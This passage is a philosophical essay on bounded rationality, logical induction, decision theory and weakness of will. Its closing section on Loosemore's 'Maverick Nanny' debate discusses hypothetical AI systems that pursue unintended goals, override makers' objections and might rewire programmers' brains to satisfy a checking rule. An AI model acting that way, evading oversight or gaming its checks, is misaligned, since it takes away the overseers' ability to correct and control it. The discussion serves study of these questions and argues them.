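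Thorstad disagrees, partly because of a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. They may be right not to check every quick answer, because checking takes effort and most quick answers are fine. Simon's rule would then make this answer rational. But when someone shows people the mistake, they withdraw the answer instead of defending it as a good use of their attention. Thorstad would say that they were rational to trust the quick method but that the belief it gave them was irrational.

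Now suppose Clara declines to spend $50 on the computation, guesses 3 and loses. She was right not to compute. Her guess was rational if we judge it by her own probabilities, since no other digit was a better choice, but irrational if we judge it by those of an omniscient person, who would know the digit is 7. Thorstad's distinction works with either set of probabilities, so we can't use it to decide whether Clara ought to be omniscient.

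His point about withdrawing answers does help, though. If Clara had known that the digit was odd and guessed 4 in a hurry, she would have admitted the mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. When she learns that the digit is 7, she will wish she had guessed 7 instead of 3, but she will have no reason to think that she reasoned badly. This suggests that guessing 4 would have been irrational, while guessing 3 was merely wrong.

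### Is omniscience still the ideal?

Many philosophers accept that nobody could be logically omniscient but still think that a perfectly rational person would be. David Christensen defends this view with an example. Kelly believes that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. This is a serious failure of reason. Someone who believed only the general statement would not be making the same mistake. Christensen thinks that someone who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. On this view, Clara's 10% falls short of perfection, much as Garry Kasparov fell short of perfect chess, although nobody would blame either of them.

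Dogramaci argues that this fails on both possible meanings of "ideally rational." On one, the phrase describes a theory that ignores people's limits, which makes the theory easier to work with but doesn't show that its strange results are true. In Clara's case, the theory would ignore the effort of computing, which made the bet a problem.

Or it could describe a person who obeys every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited speed or memory, because "calculate faster" isn't a norm of rationality. He compares the perfect calculator to someone who counts the jellybeans in every jar, which nobody ought to do.

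Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake with Harman's idea that we shouldn't clutter our minds with pointless conclusions, but should believe a simple or recognised consequence of what we know if we are interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, but most people have no such interest in Fermat's Last Theorem. Dogramaci also rejects the comparison with chess, because a chess player has to make a move, whereas a believer can often form no opinion at all.

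Savage's bet is a harder case for him than either of these, because Clara is very interested in the digit and has to name one. She is excused because the digit is not a simple consequence of what she knows, and she won't recognise it as a consequence until she has done the computation. Christensen could reply that each step of the computation is simple, and that if Clara ought to be interested in every step, she ought to take them all.

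Dogramaci can answer this, because he allows that practical reasons may determine what she ought to be interested in. If the computation costs $2, she has good reason to care about each step, and guessing would be foolish. If it costs $50, she has no such reason. This gives the right result in both cases, but it makes what she ought to believe depend partly on the price of computer time. People who think that logic alone sets the standard will find that hard to accept.

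Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we already accept something similar about actions. Nobody can require you to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when you could take the train. He thinks mental limits matter in the same way. He leaves open whether ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of judging people, but leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes people's limits into account.

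Omniscience provides a standard for Clara's answer, just as multiplication provides one for a calculator's. By that standard, 7 is right and 3 is wrong. But it is a poor standard for her reasoning, because paying $50 to meet it would leave her $41 worse off than she could expect to be by guessing.

### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring try to keep the laws of probability without asking too much of Clara. Requiring her to make every easy inference would again require omniscience, so their model describes only what she could come to believe by reasoning. In the model, she can apply rules such as modus ponens up to n times. If she can infer B from A within n steps, and she gives A a probability of x, then she can reason her way to a probability of at least x for B. For example, if she is 70% confident that it is raining, one step of reasoning is enough for her to become at least 70% confident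 that it is raining or snowing.

Suppose it takes a trillion steps to derive the digit from the axioms, and Clara can manage a million. Nothing in the model then implies that she can become certain of the digit, so giving 7 a 10% chance doesn't count as an error. Someone who could manage a trillion steps could become certain, and an agent with no limit on n would be logically omniscient.

Critics have objected that the model describes which inferences people can make but not which they should make. Skipper and Bjerring answer that a formal theory shouldn't prescribe inferences, just as it doesn't prescribe which evidence to collect. That is reasonable, but Clara still has to choose, and Good's calculation can help her. If each step cost a millionth of a dollar, the most she should pay is $9, which would buy nine million steps. Reaching the digit takes a trillion steps, so she should guess.

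The model has a problem if she does compute the digit. It represents her uncertainty with ten imagined worlds, one for each digit, and nine of these worlds are impossible. Reasoning adds conclusions to the worlds but never removes anything. Once she infers that the digit is 7, that statement is true in all ten worlds, so she is certain of it. But "the digit is 3" is still true in one of them and keeps its 10% probability. A bookmaker could then sell her a ticket on 7 for $1 and a ticket on 3 for 10 cents, and pay out only $1. The obvious fix is to discard any world in which she has found a contradiction, which would leave only the one where the digit is 7.

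Neither this model nor Dogramaci's norms require Clara to treat the ten digits alike before she computes anything. She could give 3 a 91% chance and each of the others 1%, and her probabilities would still add up to 100%. She would then value a guess at $9.10 and refuse to pay even $1 to learn the digit. Nothing is obviously wrong with those numbers if she makes only one bet. If she made a thousand bets on digits at different positions in pi, with the same confidence in 3, she would expect to win 910 of them and would probably win about 100. She could notice this and correct her probabilities without computing any digit in advance. An algorithm called logical induction learns from its record in a similar way.

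## Logical induction: an algorithm that approaches consistency over time

Clara could learn from a thousand bets that she was too confident of the digit 3. No program can give every statement of arithmetic a coherent probability from the start, however fast the computer. Such a program could have saved Clara her losses, because it would give every theorem a probability of 1 and every statement that the axioms refute a probability of 0. Other statements could have probabilities in between, but if two statements could not both be true, the probability that one of them was true would have to be the sum of their separate probabilities.

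### A statement about its own probability

Suppose someone has written such a program, which takes any statement of arithmetic, calculates for a while, and then prints a probability. Because statements about numbers can describe every step of a calculation, we can use a technique of Gödel's to construct a statement, X, that is true exactly when the program gives X a probability below 1/2. Suppose we now run the program on X.

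- If it prints a number below 1/2, X is true. The record of the calculation amounts to a proof of X, so a coherent program would have printed 1.
- If it prints 1/2 or more, X is false. The record amounts to a disproof of X, so a coherent program would have printed 0.

The program is incoherent either way. Rewriting it to deal with X doesn't help, because the new program will have an X of its own. The argument works for any consistent axioms that can describe calculations, including Peano's.

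This difficulty remains even if the program has no time limit for each answer, whereas Cherniak's was that checking for contradictions can take too long. If a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain or a machine does, then no physical reasoner with a definite probability for every statement of arithmetic is coherent at any moment. A reasoner could avoid the problem by assigning no probability to statements like X. It could also keep revising its probabilities so that they came ever closer to a coherent assignment without reaching it.

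A program could get closer to consistency simply by giving every statement a probability of 0 and changing this to 1 when it found a proof. Every theorem would end up with the right probability. But Clara needs sensible probabilities before her digit has been computed, and until then the program would give all ten possibilities a probability of 0.

### A market in theorems

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that approaches consistency over time. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, which Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, calls a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

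The market has three parts. The first is a deductive process, which releases more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. (A "day" is just one round of the algorithm and may last any length of time.)

The second part is the reasoner, who sets a price between 0 and 1 on each sentence every day. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at that price.

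The third part is the traders, which are betting strategies that buy or sell shares based on the day's prices and all earlier ones. Only efficient traders count, meaning that the time a trader takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many sentences will still be unsettled on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares may be unclear. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that fits the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives a possible value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level, which means the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded loss. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader, meaning one with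 limited computing power, can exploit.

Suppose P and not-P both have a price of 0.6. As with the two tickets on rain, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, owe $1 and keep 20 cents. If the prices stay the same, the trader can do this every day, and the risk-free profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep these prices. It can't keep both prices at 0.4 either, because a trader could buy the pair for 80 cents and collect $1.

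A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

The criterion allows traders limited profits but not unlimited ones. If P and not-P are both priced at 60 cents on only one day, a trader who sells one of each makes 20 cents but can't repeat the trade the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to 0 on day 23. So a logical inductor may contradict itself badly on any particular day, as long as its mistakes don't allow an efficient trader to make unlimited profits.

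This makes the criterion much weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books. By the usual standard, one bookmaker who knew Clara's digit was enough to make her irrational. In this market, a trader could store a million digits of pi in its program and win money on each one. But once those ran out, it would need a method for predicting new ones.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm has to withstand infinitely many efficient traders. To do this, it combines them into a single fund and then chooses prices at which the fund can hardly make any money.

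The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a time limit. On day n it runs the first n programs on the list, and any program that exceeds its time limit places no order. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, so each one eventually joins the market.

The algorithm then gives each trader a budget, because a reckless trader could lose enough to offset another's profits. The fund includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and the algorithm shrinks any order that might make a copy lose more than its budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the fund can lose at most $2 in total. But if any trader could make unlimited profits, the fund would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares.

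Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the fund has nothing to gain from its orders. Suppose there is only one sentence and the fund contains two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first orders 0.6 − p shares, so it buys when the price is below 60 cents and sells when it is above. The second orders 0.9 − p shares but has half the weight. At 70 cents, the first trader sells 0.1 shares and the second buys 0.2, which counts as 0.1 at half weight. The orders cancel, so the algorithm sets the price at 70 cents.

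With many sentences, the fund's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. A rule can adjust all the prices at once, raising each by the number of shares the fund wants to buy or lowering it by the number the fund wants to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. If this rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the fund buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain.

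The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough. On day n it accepts prices at which the fund gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the unsettled sentences turn out. The fund's total profit therefore stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. Since the fund can't make unlimited profits, no efficient trader can.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. This condition matters for a version of X that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Without this condition, a trader could buy X at any price below 50 cents, sell it at any other price, and always make money. If orders have to change smoothly, there must be a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents. It gets so close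 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on, so the sentence that defeats every coherent program causes no problem for this algorithm.

### Coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low, sell it when it was high, and make at least 20 cents on every round. So there is always a limiting price:

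P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞.

These limiting prices are coherent. With ⊢ for "the axioms prove", the three conditions are:

- If ⊢ φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If ⊢ ¬φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If ⊢ ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P∞(φ ∨ ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The proofs resemble the example of P and not-P. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process released the theorem, then buy a share every day and make 10 cents each time.

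The limiting prices are coherent, so by the argument about X, no program can compute them. The algorithm can compute the prices for any given day, but they will not all have reached their limits by that day.

Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. One example is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove if the statement is true. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic gives this statement a probability that stays below 1 even in the limit. But its probability that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of up to a million symbols does approach 1. The same holds if the maximum proof length changes from day to day, as long as a program can compute it from the day's number.

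Logical induction also can't always become certain of a true generalisation by checking instances. Suppose that every number has some property but the axioms can't prove this. We might expect a good reasoner to approach certainty that every number has the property as it checked more numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this for all such generalisations and also become coherent in the limit.

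### Learning before the proof arrives

Logical inductors are more useful than the program that waits for proofs because they learn patterns. Suppose a slow computer program prints 0, 1 or 2 whatever number we give it, but the axioms don't prove this in general. For each number n, we can still prove that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 by running it, which might take millions of days. A logical inductor will eventually start giving these statements probabilities close to 1 long before the runs finish. For any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that we can write down efficiently,

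Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If this failed, a trader could profit by buying shares in the theorems while they were cheap and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who demanded rigorous proofs but kept receiving unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of the formulas had turned out to be right, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

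A logical inductor also learns how statements are related before it learns which of them are true. The nth number printed by the slow program is 0, 1 or 2, so exactly one of three statements about it is true. If n is large enough, the probabilities the inductor gives these statements on day n will add up to nearly 1, even if it has not yet learned which one is true. Similarly, if we could efficiently list groups of seven statements with exactly three true in each, the probabilities in each group would eventually add up to about 3.

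I think these results bear more directly on the value of consistency than coherence in the limit does. The inductor learns which statements exclude one another, rather than starting with a rule that its probabilities must fit together. It learns this the same way it learns any other pattern, because a trader could profit if it didn't.

For statements without a better pattern, the inductor learns how often similar ones are true. Take a sequence of very remote digits of pi, and let φₙ be the statement that the nth of them is a 7. Suppose a tenth of these statements are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of them in which the proportion is different. Then

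Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1 as n → ∞.

A logical inductor might begin with Clara's 91% confidence that a digit is 3, but it couldn't stay that confident for digit after digit. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the inductor's probability that it is 3 moves to 0 or 1. Before that, 10% is the best estimate anyone with the inductor's resources could make, and Savage's bettor needed an estimate of this kind.

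Logical inductors also trust their own future beliefs. If f(n) is a later day and Eₙ is the average value that the inductor expects on day n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Today's probability is close to the inductor's expected value for its later probability. Suppose instead that φ cost 30 cents today, but the inductor's expected value for next week's price was 50 cents. A trader could buy a share of φ for 30 cents and sell a promise to pay next week's price for 50 cents. Next week the trader could sell the share, use the money to keep the promise, and have 20 cents left.

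A stronger theorem states, roughly, that if the inductor learned it would later be more than 95% confident of φ, it would become at least about 95% confident now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with ordinary logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong formal system that proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ is inconsistent. The inductor avoids this inconsistency because its trust is a matter of degree. It also makes exceptions for sentences like X. If X is true only when next week's probability for it is below 50%, then learning that next week's probability will be 60% is a reason to reject X.

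### No deadline and no decisions

MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)." To accept a set of prices, the algorithm has to check them against every way of making the relevant sentences true or false. This amounts to a truth table, and if the fund traded 138 sentences in a day, the table could already be too long for Cherniak's computer. Only the traders are required to be efficient, not the algorithm they fail to exploit.

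Even a faster algorithm would not let us work out when to start trusting its prices. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence was a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a price below a threshold after the computed day. If the sentence was a theorem, the first search would succeed. If it wasn't, its price would approach a limit below $1, so the second would succeed. But Church and Turing showed that no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem, so no program can compute these days for every sentence and threshold.

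All the theorems are about what happens eventually, which is a serious weakness in a theory of bounded agents. A logical inductor could produce nonsense for the first trillion days. The theorems don't guarantee that on day 1,000 Clara will assign 10% to each digit, or even that her ten probabilities will add up to 1. They do show that a computable reasoner can improve in all these ways at once, which wasn't obvious given that no such reasoner can ever be coherent.

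Clara also had to decide whether to spend $50 on computing her digit. Logical induction doesn't help with this, because it has no way to compare the cost of thinking about a question with the value of the answer.

Choosing actions with a logical inductor is also hard. The obvious method, estimating how good the results of each action would be and taking the action with the best estimate, can leave a false belief uncorrected. Suppose an agent is convinced that a safe bridge will collapse under it. It never crosses, so bets on what will happen if it does cross are never settled, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake. The agent could settle the bets by crossing at random now and then, but it seems odd for rationality to require this.

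### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead. Its agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this.

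The agent learns by testing hypotheses. In this theory, a hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

1. On average, its own estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must have followed the hypothesis's advice again and again, and the total shortfall between what the hypothesis promised and what the agent received must grow without limit.

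An agent can meet either condition alone without choosing well. It could meet the first by always choosing badly and expecting little, and the second by always estimating a reward of 1, since no hypothesis could predict a higher reward. To meet both, the agent has to find good options and take them.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take a fixed sum, which varies from round to round, or bet on a new and very remote binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Following it always earns what it promises, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the fixed sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting earns about 0.5 on average, so the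 agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and the fixed sum. By the first condition, its rewards must match these estimates on average. It can only achieve this by taking the bet when the fixed sum is below 0.5 and the fixed sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody has shown whether the nth digit of pi can be guessed better than chance in fewer than about n steps, so the example assumes that the digits are as unpredictable as they look.

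An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 every time it wins, so it soon runs out of money.

Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so the agent never stops testing it. The first hypothesis on the list might get 1/n in round n. These allowances add up to about 7.5 over a thousand rounds, enough to cover 18 losses of 0.4, and to about 14.4 over a million rounds, enough for 35. The agent tests the hypothesis less and less often as the rounds go on.

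This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't do without the extra time. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could predict its choice in every round, recommend something else, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false.

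### What the agent can achieve

If an efficient method can always find an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. If the agent can always leave a series of trades with what it had at the start, nobody can keep taking money from it indefinitely, though it may lose some while it is learning. The agent also learns to value a gamble with unpredictable results, such as a bet on the digits of pi, at its average payoff.

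The theory also covers decisions that depend on a prediction of the agent. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would choose. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1 and it should choose B, but if it knew it would choose B, B would be worth nothing and it should choose A. So no logically omniscient agent can follow the standard theory here. The agent that tests hypotheses finds that B pays nothing whenever it chooses B, and learns to choose A almost every time.

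I think Oesterheld and colleagues are right to judge a learning agent by the rewards it actually gets. A common alternative is to judge it by regret, the difference between those rewards and what it could have got by following the best available advice. By that standard, an agent that always takes A does badly because B would have given a reward of 1 each time, even though the agent could never have collected that reward.

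Their last main theorem is about two such agents playing a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation gives each player more (say, 0.6) than mutual defection (say, 0.3). Two of these agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. This could happen if they tended to test defection in the same rounds, since each would then get 0.3 from defecting and defection would look worse than cooperation. The theorem shows that some pairs of agents will cooperate, but not that most will. It allows almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves.

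Like logical induction, the theory has no guarantees for any particular time. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could show how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent also has to keep testing advice that sounds good, which is sensible when the worst result is a reward of 0 and another round always follows. It would be a poor policy for someone choosing between wild mushrooms, because one bad test could be fatal.

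The agent needs to be consistent only about rewards to do well. It can meet both conditions and still contradict itself about arithmetic when no reward depends on the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether someone could strengthen the conditions so that the agent also became coherent, as a logical inductor does.

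## People and machines that act against their stated values

The agent that auctions its decisions always follows the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward, so it never concludes that one option is best and then takes another. People often seem to act against their own conclusions, for example by staying on the sofa after deciding that they ought to go to bed. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best.

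Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes a man called Jimmy who eats chocolate mousse although he thinks dry cereal would be healthier. That alone doesn't make him akratic, because he may well think the mousse is the better dessert once he takes taste into account. He would be akratic if he had weighed taste against health, judged the cereal better overall, and eaten the mousse anyway.

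### Davidson's puzzle

Socrates thought that akrasia never happens. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he says that nobody who believes a better course of action is open to them will carry on with a worse one. The English philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in the 1950s. He thought that judging you ought to get up involves telling yourself to get up, and that if you could obey that command and don't, you haven't sincerely accepted it. On this view, some people who seem akratic are unable to do what they think best, like Medea, whom Hare considered powerless against her passions. The others don't really think it best, and are only repeating what other people would say they ought to do.

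Both of these things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. Hare's contemporary J. L. Austin described taking two segments of an ice-cream dessert that was divided into one per diner. He didn't lose control or snatch at the dish, and he wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

The American philosopher Donald Davidson was certain that akrasia happens. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he explained why it looks impossible by setting out three plausible claims:

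1. If we judge one action to be better than another, we want to do it more.
2. If we want to do one action more than another, and believe we are free to do either, then we will do the one we want more if we intentionally do either.
3. We sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that another would be better.

As with Joe's three beliefs about Wednesday, any two of these claims could be true together, but apparently not all three. If people always want most what they judge best, and always do what they want most, then they always do what they judge best.

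Davidson's solution was to distinguish a conditional judgement from an unconditional one. The conditional judgement "Given all the reasons I have considered, refusing the cake is better" doesn't logically entail the unconditional judgement "Refusing the cake is better." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic person to Hercule Poirot, who may think all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

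Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the distinction to a woman who eats the cake. She judges that not eating it would be better given everything she has considered, including her health, but that eating it would be better given how delicious it is. She draws her unconditional conclusion from the deliciousness alone and acts on it. The first two claims hold, because she most wants what she unconditionally judges best and does what she most wants. The third claim is also true, because she acts against her judgement about all the reasons taken together.

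On this account her mistake is to break what Davidson called the principle of continence, that we should do whatever all the available reasons favour, but she doesn't contradict herself. The lecture notes compare this principle to the rule that we should believe the hypothesis all our evidence supports.

Many philosophers think Davidson explained only some cases of akrasia. Michael Bratman imagined a man called Sam who has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have drawn the unconditional conclusion, so by Davidson's principles he should have stopped.

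The obvious alternative is to deny that we always want most what we judge best. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) does this, arguing that Davidson's solution merely rephrases the problem. The philosopher Alfred Mele developed a theory of this kind, in which how strongly we want something may not match how highly we value it. One reason is that immediate rewards attract us more than we think they should. For example, Sam can drink the wine on the table now but won't get the headache until tomorrow.

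A want can be stronger than its owner thinks it should be and still be resistible. Sam, for example, would presumably put the bottle away if his employer came to the door. This is a reply to critics who object that Sam may be no freer than Medea if a want can move him regardless of what he thinks of it. Mele's account therefore fits Sam better than Davidson's does, although it has to explain why Sam's choice puzzles us and Jimmy's doesn't.

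### Irrational but not unintelligent

Sam's choice is puzzling because it makes no sense by his own standards. He has a reason to drink, since he enjoys it, but given what he thinks about tomorrow morning, he has no reason he would accept for drinking rather than stopping. This is why Davidson and many others have treated akrasia as a clear failure of rationality.

Sam's lapse isn't a failure of reasoning, because he foresaw the headache and decided that avoiding it mattered more than the wine. A less intelligent drinker might not foresee the headache, but a more intelligent Sam would reach the same conclusion and might still keep drinking. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, akrasia does reduce it somewhat, because Sam misses a goal he could have reached. But someone can lapse like this every weekend and still be excellent at chess or medicine.

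Some philosophers deny that akrasia is always irrational, because the judgement that a person acts against may itself be bad. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. When she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should carry on, even though the subject doesn't suit her talents. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but in line with most of her other beliefs and desires. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand his friend Jim over to the authorities as a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to.

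Defenders of the usual view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, because she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. This is a fair criticism of how she reached her decision. But it would be strange to advise Huck to become more consistent by handing Jim over. He would do better to change his judgement, and until he does, acting on it would make things worse.

### The Maverick Nanny

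People who worry about AI more often imagine a machine that acts against its makers' stated values than one that, like Emily and Huck, acts against its own. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. MIRI similarly described a superintelligence that rewires people so that they are happiest when sitting quietly in jars.

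Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that such stories are incoherent. Marcus's machine, which Loosemore calls the Maverick Nanny, is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it. It must therefore understand that people don't want the drip, and its makers will be telling it so. If a person suggested making everyone happy this way, most of us would doubt their sanity.

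Loosemore thinks the stories take for granted a particular kind of AI. It stores explicit statements about the world, derives more of them by fixed rules, and chooses whatever scores highest on a goal that is written in the same form. The storytellers also assume what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Once the machine has concluded that a plan serves its goal, it can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever evidence turns up. His argument against such a machine runs roughly as follows:

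1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Its makers tell it that the drip plan results from an error, and it has overwhelming evidence that they are right.
3. It carries out the plan anyway, so it acts as if its conclusions could not be wrong.
4. It therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible.
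5. No superintelligence could tolerate such a contradiction between its knowledge and its behaviour.

To illustrate the kind of failure he meant, Loosemore later described a gardening AI that has to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows that fire will destroy the strawberries, and it can hear people in the kitchen protesting, but it uses the flamethrower anyway and delivers charcoal.

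He concludes that a superintelligence with this design would turn itself into what he calls a swarm relaxation system, in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement of a goal could then override the rest of the system's knowledge. He argues that people are already systems of this kind, so there are about seven billion working examples of them and none of the logical kind.

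Loosemore has also argued that the Nanny would never have become superintelligent. If it ignores overwhelming evidence about happiness, it probably ignored evidence about many other things during its development. A machine that did so would have remained too stupid to threaten anyone.

### Knowing what the makers meant

The usual reply is that the Nanny can know what its makers meant without having that as its goal. It might believe that they wanted people to flourish, that they programmed it to maximise pleasure instead, that they now regret this, and that the drip would produce the most pleasure. All four beliefs could be true together. The Nanny could also admit that it makes mistakes, and it would drop the plan if it learned that the drip produced less pleasure than it had thought, but not merely because its makers had wanted something else.

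People are in a similar position with evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led our ancestors to have children. A couple who know this and use contraception are not being inconsistent, because the function that desire evolved to serve was never their own goal.

The makers of a superintelligence have to give it a goal before it is intelligent enough to work out how to write a better one. Once it is that intelligent, it will use its intelligence to pursue the goal it has. It would replace that goal with the one its makers meant only if something in the original design led it to.

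An AI's makers could try adding checking code that compares each of its plans with what they say they intended. According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky thinks this is an extremely good idea but warns that an AI might satisfy the check by rewiring its programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them.

Whether a machine disobeys its instructions by rewiring its programmers depends on what the instructions say. Rewiring them is a very good way to obey "maximise the programmers' satisfaction", but it breaks "do nothing until the programmers, as they are now, have agreed". Loosemore is right that programmers could put a rule like the second above efficiency. But they would have to get the rule right, and the stories are about how easily they might get it wrong.

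Loosemore's main answer is that he claims only that the Nanny's plan is inconsistent with the goal it is meant to serve, and that this doesn't depend on whether an AI shares human values. This is correct for some machines. A gardener that burns the strawberries it wants people to eat has failed by its own standard, and a capable gardener would notice. The same is true of a Nanny that wants people to be happy in the ordinary sense. But there is no inconsistency if the Nanny wants to keep dopamine levels high, or if the gardener only wants to clear the bed of red fruit.

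The two sides are therefore largely discussing different machines. Loosemore gives good reasons to think that a superintelligence would not defeat its own goal in a way obvious to everyone around it, but he doesn't show that its goal would be the one its makers intended.

Loosemore's claim that the Nanny would have stayed stupid has the same gap. A machine with a faulty planner makes mistakes about everything, so it probably would stay stupid. But evidence corrects wrong beliefs but not unintended goals, so a machine with the wrong goal can learn physics as well as any other. Loosemore accuses Legg and Hutter of replacing the ordinary sense of "intelligent" with one of their own, and he might say that such a machine isn't intelligent in the ordinary sense. Even if he is right about the word, the machine could still put people on a dopamine drip.

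Others reply that even a superintelligence could contain contradictions, because a complete check for them may take longer than anyone has. Loosemore answers that this might excuse a contradiction among the system's obscure beliefs, but not one in the part that controls everything else. He seems right, especially since the Nanny's makers are pointing the problem out to it.

He is less convincing on the point that people hold contradictory beliefs and are still intelligent enough to be dangerous. He rejects arguments based on humans because his opponents have so often told him not to assume that an AI will resemble a person, but his only working examples of swarm relaxation are people.

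### Three things called "its values"

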